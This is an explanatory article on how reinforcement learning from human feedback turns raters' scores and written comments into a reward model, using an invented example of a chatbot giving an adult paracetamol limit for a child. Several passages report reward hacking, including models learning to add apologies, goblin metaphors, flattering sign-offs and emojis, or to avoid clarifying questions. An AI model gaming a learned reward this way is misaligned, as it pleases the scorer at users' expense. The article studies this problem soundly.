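# Learning a reward function for a chatbot from ratings and written comments

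## How human feedback becomes a reward for a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People record their judgements of a chatbot's answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then use these predictions to train the chatbot, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked.

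*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its present form. Most chatbot developers first followed the recipe used for InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, by 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and RLHF is one ingredient among several.

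Raters, the people who judge the chatbot's answers, can give ratings or written comments. A rating scores one answer, for example with a thumbs up or down or on a five-point scale. A comment describes in free text what is good or bad about the answer.

### An answer about paracetamol

In an invented example, 20 hospital pharmacists evaluate a chatbot that answers questions about drug interactions. One pharmacist, playing a parent, asks whether her six-year-old, who has a fever and takes the epilepsy medicine carbamazepine, can have paracetamol, and how much in a day. The chatbot replies that the two medicines are safe together for a short time, but that carbamazepine may make liver damage from paracetamol more likely, so the parent should check with a doctor or pharmacist first. It adds that the limit is 4 g in 24 hours. The pharmacist rates the answer 2 out of 5 and comments, "right interaction,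 but the dose limit is for adults and I asked about a child".

Her verdict on the interaction agrees with published advice. *Taking carbamazepine with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), says that short-term use of the two together is safe. The NHS's *Taking paracetamol for children with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises parents whose child takes epilepsy medicine to check before giving paracetamol. This is because medicines that induce liver enzymes, including some epilepsy medicines, may raise the risk of liver damage, according to *Paracetamol use in infants and young children*, a 2021 article in The Pharmaceutical Journal.

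The chatbot's dose is four times the limit for a child of six or seven. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* lists 250 mg up to four times a day for that age, or 1 g in 24 hours. The chatbot gave the adult limit from the NHS's *About paracetamol for adults*, which is eight 500 mg tablets, or 4 g, in 24 hours.

### Why no formula will do

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to collect as much reward as possible. This requires a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to any answer in its context. A board game has a built-in reward, since a win counts for more than a loss, but a chatbot's answers have no such built-in score. Someone who tried to write the rule for the pharmacists' chatbot might award points for naming both medicines, including a warning, or sharing words with an expert's model answer. The paracetamol answer would do well on all of these tests because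 it differs from a good answer by only one number.

To catch the error, the rule would have to find the patient's age in the question and look up the limit for that age. It would also need clauses for low weight, liver and kidney disease, and cold remedies that also contain paracetamol. A rule that could grade every such answer would have to encode most of what a pharmacist knows. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

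For some tasks, a program can grade the chatbot's answer, and developers use the grade as the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, regard such checks as a complement to RLHF. The checks suit mathematics and coding, where correctness is objective, but capture little of helpfulness, safety or tone. For example, a program could compare the chatbot's 4 g with a table of doses, but the table wouldn't help it judge whether a worried parent would understand the warning about the liver.

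People can often recognise quality that they cannot define. RLHF relies on people finding it far easier, as Lambert puts it, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### The procedure and its objective

RLHF starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Its developers have trained it on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers, about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy, π. Given the conversation so far as a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y.

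The developers first sample one or more answers to each prompt from the policy, and raters judge them. The answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert explains that models differ in the patterns of their answers, so feedback on one model's answers is a less reliable guide to another's.

The next step is to build the reward model, usually by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the output layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the network so that its numbers match the raters' judgements as closely as possible, using a loss function that depends on whether the raters gave scores or comparisons. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

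Then the policy itself trains. It answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. InstructGPT's run drew on 31,000 prompts. The training aims at high scores, but with a restraint. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward over the prompts and the answers that π gives to them. In the second term, π₀ is the policy before training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if training has not changed the policy, and it grows as the policy moves away from π₀. The constant β sets how strongly the second term penalizes this change.

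Liu and colleagues give the exact solution for a fixed reward function:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.25, it does so about 55 times as often. An answer that the starting policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score, so this kind of training only changes how often the model gives answers it can already produce.

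Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in a shorter method. It rearranges the equation to express the reward as a function of the ratio between the new policy and the old one. Developers can then fit the policy directly to preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one) without training a separate reward model. The reward function remains implicit in the policy's probabilities.

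### Answers that nobody has rated

The pharmacists could not replace the reward model by scoring every answer themselves. If the final stage used as many prompts as InstructGPT's, with one answer to each, every member of the panel would have to read 1,550 answers for a single pass. The policy changes with each update, so the next pass would bring new answers. The reward model has to score all of these answers, almost none of which a person has seen.

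The reward model's underlying network converts each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the small open model LLaMA 7B, and the score depends on that list. Texts with similar lists get similar scores, so a low rating for one answer that gives a wrong children's dose can lower the score of another. What carries over depends on which features of the rated answers the network has tied to the ratings, and these may not be the ones the raters had in mind.

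Such mistakes matter more when the policy is trained, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, and these include some that the reward model overrates. This leads to reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores from the reward model without a matching gain in what people wanted. Liu and colleagues add that training moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent among the rated ones, so a reward model can predict the existing ratings well and still misjudge the answers that the policy learns to give.

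The flaws can be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate outside that setting. The goblins were harmless, but if the answers the pharmacists rated highest tended to end with "ask your pharmacist", a reward model could learn to reward the phrase, and the chatbot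 might learn to add it to answers that give wrong doses.

The drift penalty is the standard protection, and Casper and colleagues note that models often end up producing nonsense without it. The penalty slows the problem but does not remove it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the learned reward and the true one grows with the strength of optimisation, and that this holds across model sizes and training methods, including DPO. Fresh feedback on the current policy's answers also helps, but takes more of the raters' time.

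### What a number leaves out

A learner can infer from the 2 out of 5 alone that the paracetamol answer was poor, but not why. The pharmacist might have objected to the interaction, the dose, the tone or the length. A choice among five values carries at most 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 5), and a label on a preference pair carries at most one. The low score also applies to the whole answer, including the correct warning about the liver.

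More ratings could resolve this. If another answer had the same warning with a limit of 1 g and got 5, and a third gave 4 g to an adult and also got 5, that would suggest the rating depended on the dose and the patient's age. A model could therefore learn this from numbers in principle, provided that enough answers differed in the relevant details, but a panel of 20 will not produce many such comparisons by chance.

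From the comment alone, we learn that the interaction is not at fault and that the dose limit is wrong because it applies to a different kind of patient. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places text feedback between a bare score and a full demonstration because it can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than writing the whole answer.

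The pharmacist's comment also has gaps. It doesn't give the correct limit, and only her rating of 2 indicates how serious the mistake is. "I asked about a child" makes no sense without the question. A comment also has to be interpreted before it can enter the training calculation, whereas a number can be used directly. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that capturing language feedback in a reward model is hard, because people express themselves imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. Developers have often discarded even simpler detail. In an early Anthropic project, raters could mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale and add notes, but Lambert reports that the reward model's training reduced the scale to which answer won.

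Ratings and comments are two of five common kinds of feedback. The table applies each of them to the same answer.

| Kind | What the rater supplies | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score for one answer | 2 out of 5 |
| Comparison | A choice between answers to the same prompt | A version with the child's limit is better than this one |
| Comment | Free text on what is good or bad in an answer | "right interaction, but the dose limit is for adults…" |
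| Correction | An improved version of a given answer | The same text with 4 g changed to 1 g |
| Demonstration | A good answer written from scratch | The pharmacist's own reply to the parent |

A correction starts from a particular flawed answer, whereas *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of anything the model did. Comments are harder to classify because, in the scheme of Metz and colleagues, feedback can evaluate, instruct or describe, and a comment can do any of these. The pharmacist's comment evaluates the answer. If she had written "for a six-year-old it is 1 g", she would have corrected the answer in words, and "always match the limit to the patient's age" would be a rule for the chatbot's future answers.

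Each kind of feedback has drawbacks. Corrections take effort and depend on the rater's skill. Ratings take more thought than comparisons, and raters calibrate them differently. Comparisons are easy to give but don't show how much better the preferred answer is. Casper and colleagues show that comparisons can therefore favor the type of answer with the lower average value. Suppose a rater always values type A answers at 1. The same rater values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the rest and values them at 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average value is 1 and type B's is 4.

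Training the chatbot on the panel's feedback raises three questions. How can a score and a written comment on the same passage of a conversation both be used to train one reward function? Do the comments improve that function more than the extra ratings the pharmacists could give in the same time? Can 20 experts provide enough feedback of either kind to train a model that must score far more answers than they will ever read?

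## Tying a rating and a comment to the right part of a conversation

To turn a pharmacist's feedback into a training example for the reward model, developers need to know which answer she judged and what she had read by then. They also need to know what input the chatbot had, which may include text she never saw.

Suppose the conversation about paracetamol continues. Turn 1 was the parent's question, and turn 2 was the answer with the 4 g limit. The pharmacist, still playing the parent, asks which signs of liver damage to watch for (turn 3), and the chatbot lists them correctly (turn 4). She thanks it (turn 5), and it wishes the child a quick recovery (turn 6). Of the chatbot's three replies, only turn 2 contains an error, but that error is dangerous.

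### The feedback record

Developers can store each piece of feedback as a record with fixed fields. The table shows the record for turn 2. Its context field includes the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the chatbot) and any documents that a search step added to the question. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

| Field | In the paracetamol case | What goes wrong without it |
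|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | Conversation 417 | Parts of one chat can land in both the training and the test data, which flatters the test results |
| Turn identifier | Turn 2 | The low score may attach to a harmless answer |
| Full context | System prompt, turn 1, retrieved documents | The reward model cannot see that the patient is a child |
| Model version | The March version | Developers may chase an error that the current model no longer makes |
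| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 | A rare slip looks the same as a habit |
| Rater | Pharmacist 12 | A strict rater looks like a run of bad answers |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42 | Old and new standards mix |
| Rating | 2 out of 5 | Nothing shows how serious the fault is |
| Comment | "right interaction, but the dose limit is for adults…" | Nothing shows where the fault lies |

Developers differ in how much context they keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes reward models that receive the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports using at most ten turns of history for another Meta chatbot. Under such a limit, a child's age mentioned early in a long conversation can be cut. The reward model would then be trained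 on records where a 4 g limit is rated badly in one and well in another, with nothing to explain the difference.

Retrieved documents can change which parts of the system need fixing. If the search step had supplied the NHS page on paracetamol for adults, the chatbot would have copied its source correctly, and both the search and the policy would need fixing.

The model version matters because feedback goes out of date as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, the copy trained on the latest version's prompts scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much active users engaged with it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also correct for differences between the model that generated an answer and the model being trained. To do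 this, they need the probability that the generating model assigned to the answer, which depends on its version and temperature.

The reward model shows a similar drift over time. Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons collected up to 23 September 2024. It agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from three later batches. Guessing would give 50%.

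The rater field guards against a subtler mistake. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists confounding by user-specific factors among the obstacles to learning from preference data. If the strictest pharmacist on the panel rated all the answers about children, a reward model could learn that such answers are poor.

### One answer or the whole conversation

Lambert writes that raters usually judge only the last answer in a conversation, but that some projects collect a judgement on every answer. Developers can then unroll the conversation into several training examples. Here, the first would pair turn 1 with the answer in turn 2, the second would pair turns 1 to 3 with the answer in turn 4, and the third would pair turns 1 to 5 with the farewell. Lambert warns that unrolling can bias the data. One reason is that a chat with thirty answers produces ten times as many examples as this one,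 all from the same rater on the same subject.

Judging every reply can still produce data that are hard to learn from. Some of Meta's annotators read a stored conversation and judged its last reply, while others chatted with the character and judged each reply as it came. The latest reward model matched 74.6% of the judgements on stored conversations but only 65.0% of those made during a chat. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations vary more from batch to batch or are harder to judge.

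Now suppose the pharmacist rates only the conversation as a whole, giving it 2 out of 5. Developers have to work out how much each answer contributed to that score, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. *EIBench* (2026) notes that standard GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, applies the final reward equally to every turn. It would therefore penalize the correct list of symptoms as much as the wrong dose. Developers could measure each answer's contribution exactly by replaying the conversation from each turn with different answers and comparing the results, but *MICA* (2026) points out that the number of replays grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

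### Splitting one overall score

A cheaper method learns the split from many conversations. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes it under the name return decomposition. A model gives each answer a reward, r(turn), based on the answer and what came before it. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all rated conversations, of

(R − Σ r(turn))²

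where R is the overall rating and the sum runs over the chatbot's answers. For the pharmacist's conversation, R is 2, and all of these splits fit perfectly:

| Split | Turn 2 (dose) | Turn 4 (symptoms) | Turn 6 (farewell) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Dose at fault | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symptoms at fault | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| All credit to the farewell | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

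There are three unknowns and one equation, so infinitely many other splits also give an error of zero. More conversations narrow the choice. If a version with the child's limit got 5, and the later answers kept their rewards, the correct dose would be worth 3 points more than the wrong one. If a chat with the wrong dose and the farewell but no question about symptoms got 1, the list of symptoms would be worth 1 point. Only the combined reward of the wrong dose and the farewell would be known until some conversation included one without the other.

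Adding up the rewards for each answer assumes that pharmacists rate conversations that way, and they may not. A pharmacist might give 2 to any conversation with a dangerous dose, however many good answers it has. The five-point scale also distorts the rewards. If a perfect conversation gets 5, its answers get an average reward of 1.67 when there are three of them, but only 0.5 when there are ten.

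*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes, after each of which a participant rated how positive or negative they felt overall. The best method was randomised return decomposition, which estimates the sum from a sample of the turns. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) had introduced it as intermediate between least-squares splitting and equal shares. The method's squared error on the overall ratings was 172, compared with 245 for always predicting the mean and 394 for a method based on equal shares.

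The better fit did not produce a better chatbot. The rewards for single turns hardly varied, and when Lee and colleagues used them to train the language model Llama 2, crowd workers scored it below the original Llama 2 on all eight qualities they judged. The share of cases in which workers would use the chatbot again fell from 28% to 11%. The researchers then added a second signal for each turn, based on whether the listener's face looked positive afterwards. Training on both signals raised the share to 42%, and the resulting model beat the original on six of the eight qualities and roughly matched it on the other two. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be luck, but the overall score alone clearly did not give the model enough information.

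Text chats don't show the user's face, so researchers have looked for other evidence about single turns. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) labelled each reply from Meta's BlenderBot based on the user's next message. They trained classifiers to predict these labels, then used the classifiers to pick the best of 20 candidate replies. Choosing replies likely to draw at least 20 words from the user beat the original chatbot by 12 percentage points in human comparisons. Choosing replies likely to draw any response gave no improvement and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%. *EIBench* instead uses a simulated user and rewards each reply by the change in that user's emotional state.

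Neither signal would reveal the paracetamol error. A real or simulated parent who doesn't know the limit for children would thank the chatbot for its clear answer. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) proposes having a language model read the transcript and divide the overall score among the turns. A model that can recognize a wrong dose for a child might divide the score correctly, but only the total would come from the pharmacist, and the split would come from the model's assessment of each answer. The pharmacist could identify the error directly by rating turn 2 or saying in a comment that the dose was wrong.

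### Meta's models of users' thumbs

Nie and colleagues found that part of the problem of splitting a score remains even with thumbs up and down, which attach to single answers. Meta's team developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Alongside a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, they built smaller models to predict whether a user would respond to a given answer with a thumbs up, thumbs down, heart reaction or written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

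In a small study, predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation agreed well with the main reward model. Nie and colleagues still judged such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They give four reasons but no measurements for any of them, so the reasons are best read as the experience of one large team.

The first is late feedback. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed, so the models came to prefer long answers over questions. This would be dangerous in the pharmacists' chatbot, because "How old is the patient?" may be the best reply to a question about doses.

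Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, and the models learned to favour flattery. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with heart reactions, which often came at the end of a conversation. When they trained the chatbot too heavily on predicted hearts, it began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies.

The other two faults concern the context more than the answer. The proportion of positive ratings varied widely between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the task. The models also relied too heavily on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns. Such shortcuts can add a bonus that depends only on the prompt x. In the formula given earlier for the best policy, this bonus raises the reward of every answer equally, so Z(x) cancels it. The model can therefore predict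 ratings well while giving the policy little help in choosing between answers. It can also do harm if an answer earns the bonus by steering the user towards a task that people rate highly.

Meta kept two of the models, those predicting a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation, but only for rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the top answer is added to the data for further training if its score passes a threshold. The two models' predictions served as additional scores in the ranking. This exploits their flaws less than reinforcement learning does, because they only help choose among a few answers already written. A failed release had also made the team cautious. On prompts from users, a reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth was 2.9%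 lower in the live test.

### Which answers people rate

Most answers get no rating. Users of a coding chatbot in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns. The rated answers are also not a random sample. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) explains that standard methods assume ratings are "missing at random", meaning the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Ratings on film sites violate this assumption because people tend to rate films they like. Chatbot users may show the opposite bias, since *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that they are more likely to give feedback when dissatisfied.

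The usual correction is to weight each rating by 1/p, where p is the probability that someone would rate that answer. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) developed the approach for recommender systems, and *CausalRM* applies it to reward models. Suppose the chatbot gives 800 answers about painkillers, 10% of them wrong, and 200 about blood thinners, 40% of them wrong. The true error rate is 16%. The pharmacists worry more about blood thinners, so they rate 100 of those answers and only 40 of the others. If the rated answers have the same error rates as the rest, the pharmacists mark 44 of the 140 wrong, or 31%. Weighting each painkiller rating by 20 and each blood thinner rating by 2 gives the correct estimate of 16%.

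This works because the pharmacists' choice of which answers to rate depended only on the topic. Suppose instead that they rated all 80 wrong answers about blood thinners and only 20 of the 120 correct ones. They would still have rated half of the answers on that topic, so the weights would stay the same, but the estimate would be 24%. Picking out errors also harms a reward model more than selecting by topic does, because it skews the ratings within a topic. Selecting only by topic leaves those ratings representative, and the model receives the topic as part of its input.

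Small probabilities cause a different problem. If an answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rated, its rating gets a weight of 1,000, so one careless click can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ratings. *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes a partial remedy, rescaling the weights by their total. If nobody rates a kind of answer, no weight can replace the missing ratings. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) notes that, to estimate the probabilities, the 2016 method needs either ratings from a randomised trial or outside information about users and items. *Be Causal* (2021) adds that results are sensitive to how researchers estimate the probabilities.

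Weighting gave mixed results in a test by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They took three datasets with known judgements and simulated users who copied some of the answers they liked and none of those they disliked. A basic reward model counted every uncopied answer as disliked, much as Han and colleagues counted every answer without a heart as a 0. Weighting raised the share of variation in the true judgements that the model explained from 55% to 59% on one dataset, made almost no difference on another, and cut it from 12% to 6% on the third. The weighted model still counted uncopied answers as disliked, an error that weighting cannot correct. Wang and colleagues' own method separately estimates whether a user liked an answer and whether that user would act on it. It explained between 31% and 79% of the variation,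 although their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the probabilities are correct.

With a panel of 20, the developers can avoid most of this estimation by choosing which answers the panel rates. They might randomly select one in 50 routine answers and one in five answers about high-risk medicines, so the correct weights are exactly 50 and 5. If a pharmacist skips an answer, the record should still be kept with an empty rating. Otherwise, the developers can't see how her choices affect which answers are rated.

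### Comments about another turn or the interface

The pharmacist may read to the end of the chat before she types "the dose was for an adult" in the box under the last message, turn 6. A simple system would attach the comment and her rating of 2 out of 5 to that turn. The reward model would then learn to give a lower score to a friendly farewell instead of to the message with the wrong dose.

Two turn fields in each record can prevent this, one for where the rater entered the comment and one for the turn it concerns. The form can include a prompt to click on the passage she means. For older feedback, a person or a language model can compare the comment with the transcript. Here, the match is easy because only turn 2 gives a dose. A comment such as "it didn't listen to me" could refer to several answers, so it is safer to keep it as feedback on the whole conversation than to guess.

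Even after the comment is moved, the 2 might be the pharmacist's rating of the dose or of the whole conversation, and only a separate rating for each would show which. Some faults also span several turns. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, yet the average number in the policy's answers still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages. If the chatbot had repeated the 4 g limit in turn 4, the pharmacist's comment would apply to both answers, even if she had clicked on only one.

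Other comments concern things the policy does not control. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that slow replies may lower users' opinion of an answer regardless of its content. Lambert notes that reasoning models can seem less intelligent if they reply too fast. Storing the response time lets developers check for both effects. When a comment complains only about the delay, they can leave the rating out of the reward model's training data and pass the comment to the people who run the service.

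It is not always clear whether a complaint is about the answer or the interface. A complaint about stray asterisks may mean that the app failed to display bold type, or that the chatbot wrote faulty formatting codes, as Meta's characters often did. The stored text of the answer would show which. A comment such as "slow, and the dose is wrong" needs one entry for the service and another for turn 2, and nobody can tell from the rating of 2 out of 5 how much each complaint lowered it.

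## Turning ratings into a reward function

Suppose the chatbot answers the paracetamol question again, this time with the child's limit of 1 g in 24 hours, and the pharmacist gives the new answer 4 out of 5. Before developers can train the reward model on that 4, they have to decide whether to treat it as a quantity, a rank, or one side of a comparison with the earlier answer, which got 2. The choice determines the loss function, the formula whose value they try to minimize during training.

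| Reading of the 4 | What the reward model should learn | Loss function |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | The answer is worth 4 points, as far above a 3 as a 3 is above a 2 | Squared error |
| A rank | The answer is better than a 3 and worse than a 5 | Ordinal regression |
| One side of a comparison | The answer is better than the one that got 2 for the same question | Bradley–Terry |

### Squared error

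If a pharmacist's rating of 4 is treated as a quantity, the loss is (r − 4)², where r is the reward model's score for the answer. A score of 3 gives a loss of 1 and a score of 2 gives a loss of 4, so training corrects large errors more strongly than small ones. When several pharmacists rate the same answer, the score with the lowest total loss is the average of their ratings. If ten pharmacists rate an answer 5 and ten rate it 1, the target is therefore 3, the same as for an answer that all 20 rate 3.

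Squared error also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, which matters because reinforcement learning maximises an average. Suppose one style of answer states a dose straight away and gets 5 in 80% of cases, but 1 in the 20% where the dose is dangerous. It averages 4.2. A more careful style first asks for the child's age and weight and always gets 4, so training favours the first style. But if the pharmacists think a dangerous dose is so bad that a 1 should count as −5, the first style's average drops to 3 and training favours the careful one. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the developers would have to ask the panel how much worse a 1 is than a 2.

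### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses only the order of the levels. For every level k except the highest, the reward model estimates P(y > k), the probability that the rating y is above k. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a model of this kind on 186,000 answers from real conversations. They used four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), which a language model had assigned after reading the user's next message. The reward is the expected level:

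R = 1 + Σ P(y > k)

The sum runs over k = 1, 2 and 3. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. These probabilities imply a 10% chance of level 1, 20% of level 2, 50% of level 3 and 20% of level 4. The average level, weighted by these chances, is also 2.8.

During training, each probability is treated as a separate yes-or-no prediction, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the correct outcomes. If the true level is 3, the rating is above 1, above 2 and not above 3, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.8, or 0.69. The loss would be 1.53 if the true level were 2, and 3.73 if it were 1. With thumbs up and down, there are only two levels, so the method becomes an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

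The usual way to produce these probabilities is to give each answer a single hidden score, s, and place thresholds along the same line. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard version, in which

P(y > k) = σ(s − ζₖ)

where ζₖ is the threshold between levels k and k + 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. An answer with s = 0 gets the probabilities in the example if the thresholds lie at −2.2, −0.85 and 1.39. Level 2 then covers a stretch of 1.35 on the line, and level 3 a stretch of 2.24. The model learns these widths from the ratings.

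The widths reflect how reliably raters tell neighbouring levels apart, which may have little to do with how much a dangerous dose would harm a patient. The expected level R also spaces the levels equally again, because it adds one point for each level. But ordinal regression gives developers a probability for every level, so they can change the levels' values after training. If level 1 counted as −5 and the other levels kept their values, the answer in the example would score 2.2 instead of 2.8. A model trained with squared error predicts only the average, so developers would have to relabel the data and train it again.

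### Bradley–Terry and the strength of a preference

A comparison uses only the fact that the answer rated 4 beat the answer rated 2. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). A one-point lead in reward gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. If the model scores the corrected answer one point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the corrected answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

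*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. One condition is that the model uses a logistic distribution with its scale fixed at 1. Differences in reward therefore measure how consistently raters choose one answer over another. If all 20 pharmacists prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the reward gap between them can grow as large as the gap between an answer that recommends a safe dose and one that recommends a fatal dose.

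The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the differences between those scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports that its best Bradley–Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on a benchmark, and that an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The paper's models trained with squared error mostly stayed within the 0-to-4 scale of the ratings, so each score could be interpreted on its own.

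Scores from reward models trained on preference pairs have no fixed zero point. This is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning, where a bonus shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out, but it is a problem when developers want to discard every answer below a set score. Peng and colleagues tested how well scores compare across prompts, using 948 answers that users had received well or badly. WildReward separated the two groups better than models trained on preference pairs did. However, the test favoured WildReward because the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and the same labelling method as its training data.

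Two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss also use the strength of the preference, m, which in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta introduced the margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), with Llama 2. Here Δ is the reward model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, −m · log σ(Δ). The table gives all three losses for a pair in which raters called the winner much better.

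| Winner's lead, Δ | Plain | Margin (m = 3) | Scaled (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is high even when the reward model ranks the two responses correctly but scores the preferred one only one point higher. The scaled loss stays below 1 for correct rankings and rises fastest when the ranking is badly wrong. Scaling the loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

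In both variants, developers choose the values of m by hand. If they set m to the difference between two ratings, such as 4 − 2, they again assume that the steps of the scale are equal. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by applying ordinal regression to the comparison itself. The hidden score is the difference r(A) − r(B), and learned thresholds divide it into seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They also penalize large thresholds, because otherwise a model that had already placed every pair in the correct level could keep lowering its loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

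They compared the method with three hand-set ones: the margin loss, the scaled loss and "soft labels", which turn each strength into a probability such as 0.95 or 0.75. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons. The best-performing version of their method, with thresholds symmetric around zero, beat the best hand-set method in seven of them. In the other five, the winner varied among the three hand-set methods, so a team that had to choose a method in advance would have a reasonable case for learning the thresholds.

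Learned thresholds helped more with predicting the strength of a preference. Of 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. When the researchers trained a model with the margin loss and fitted thresholds afterwards, the figures were 16.1% and 48.7%.

### The same answers, rated and compared

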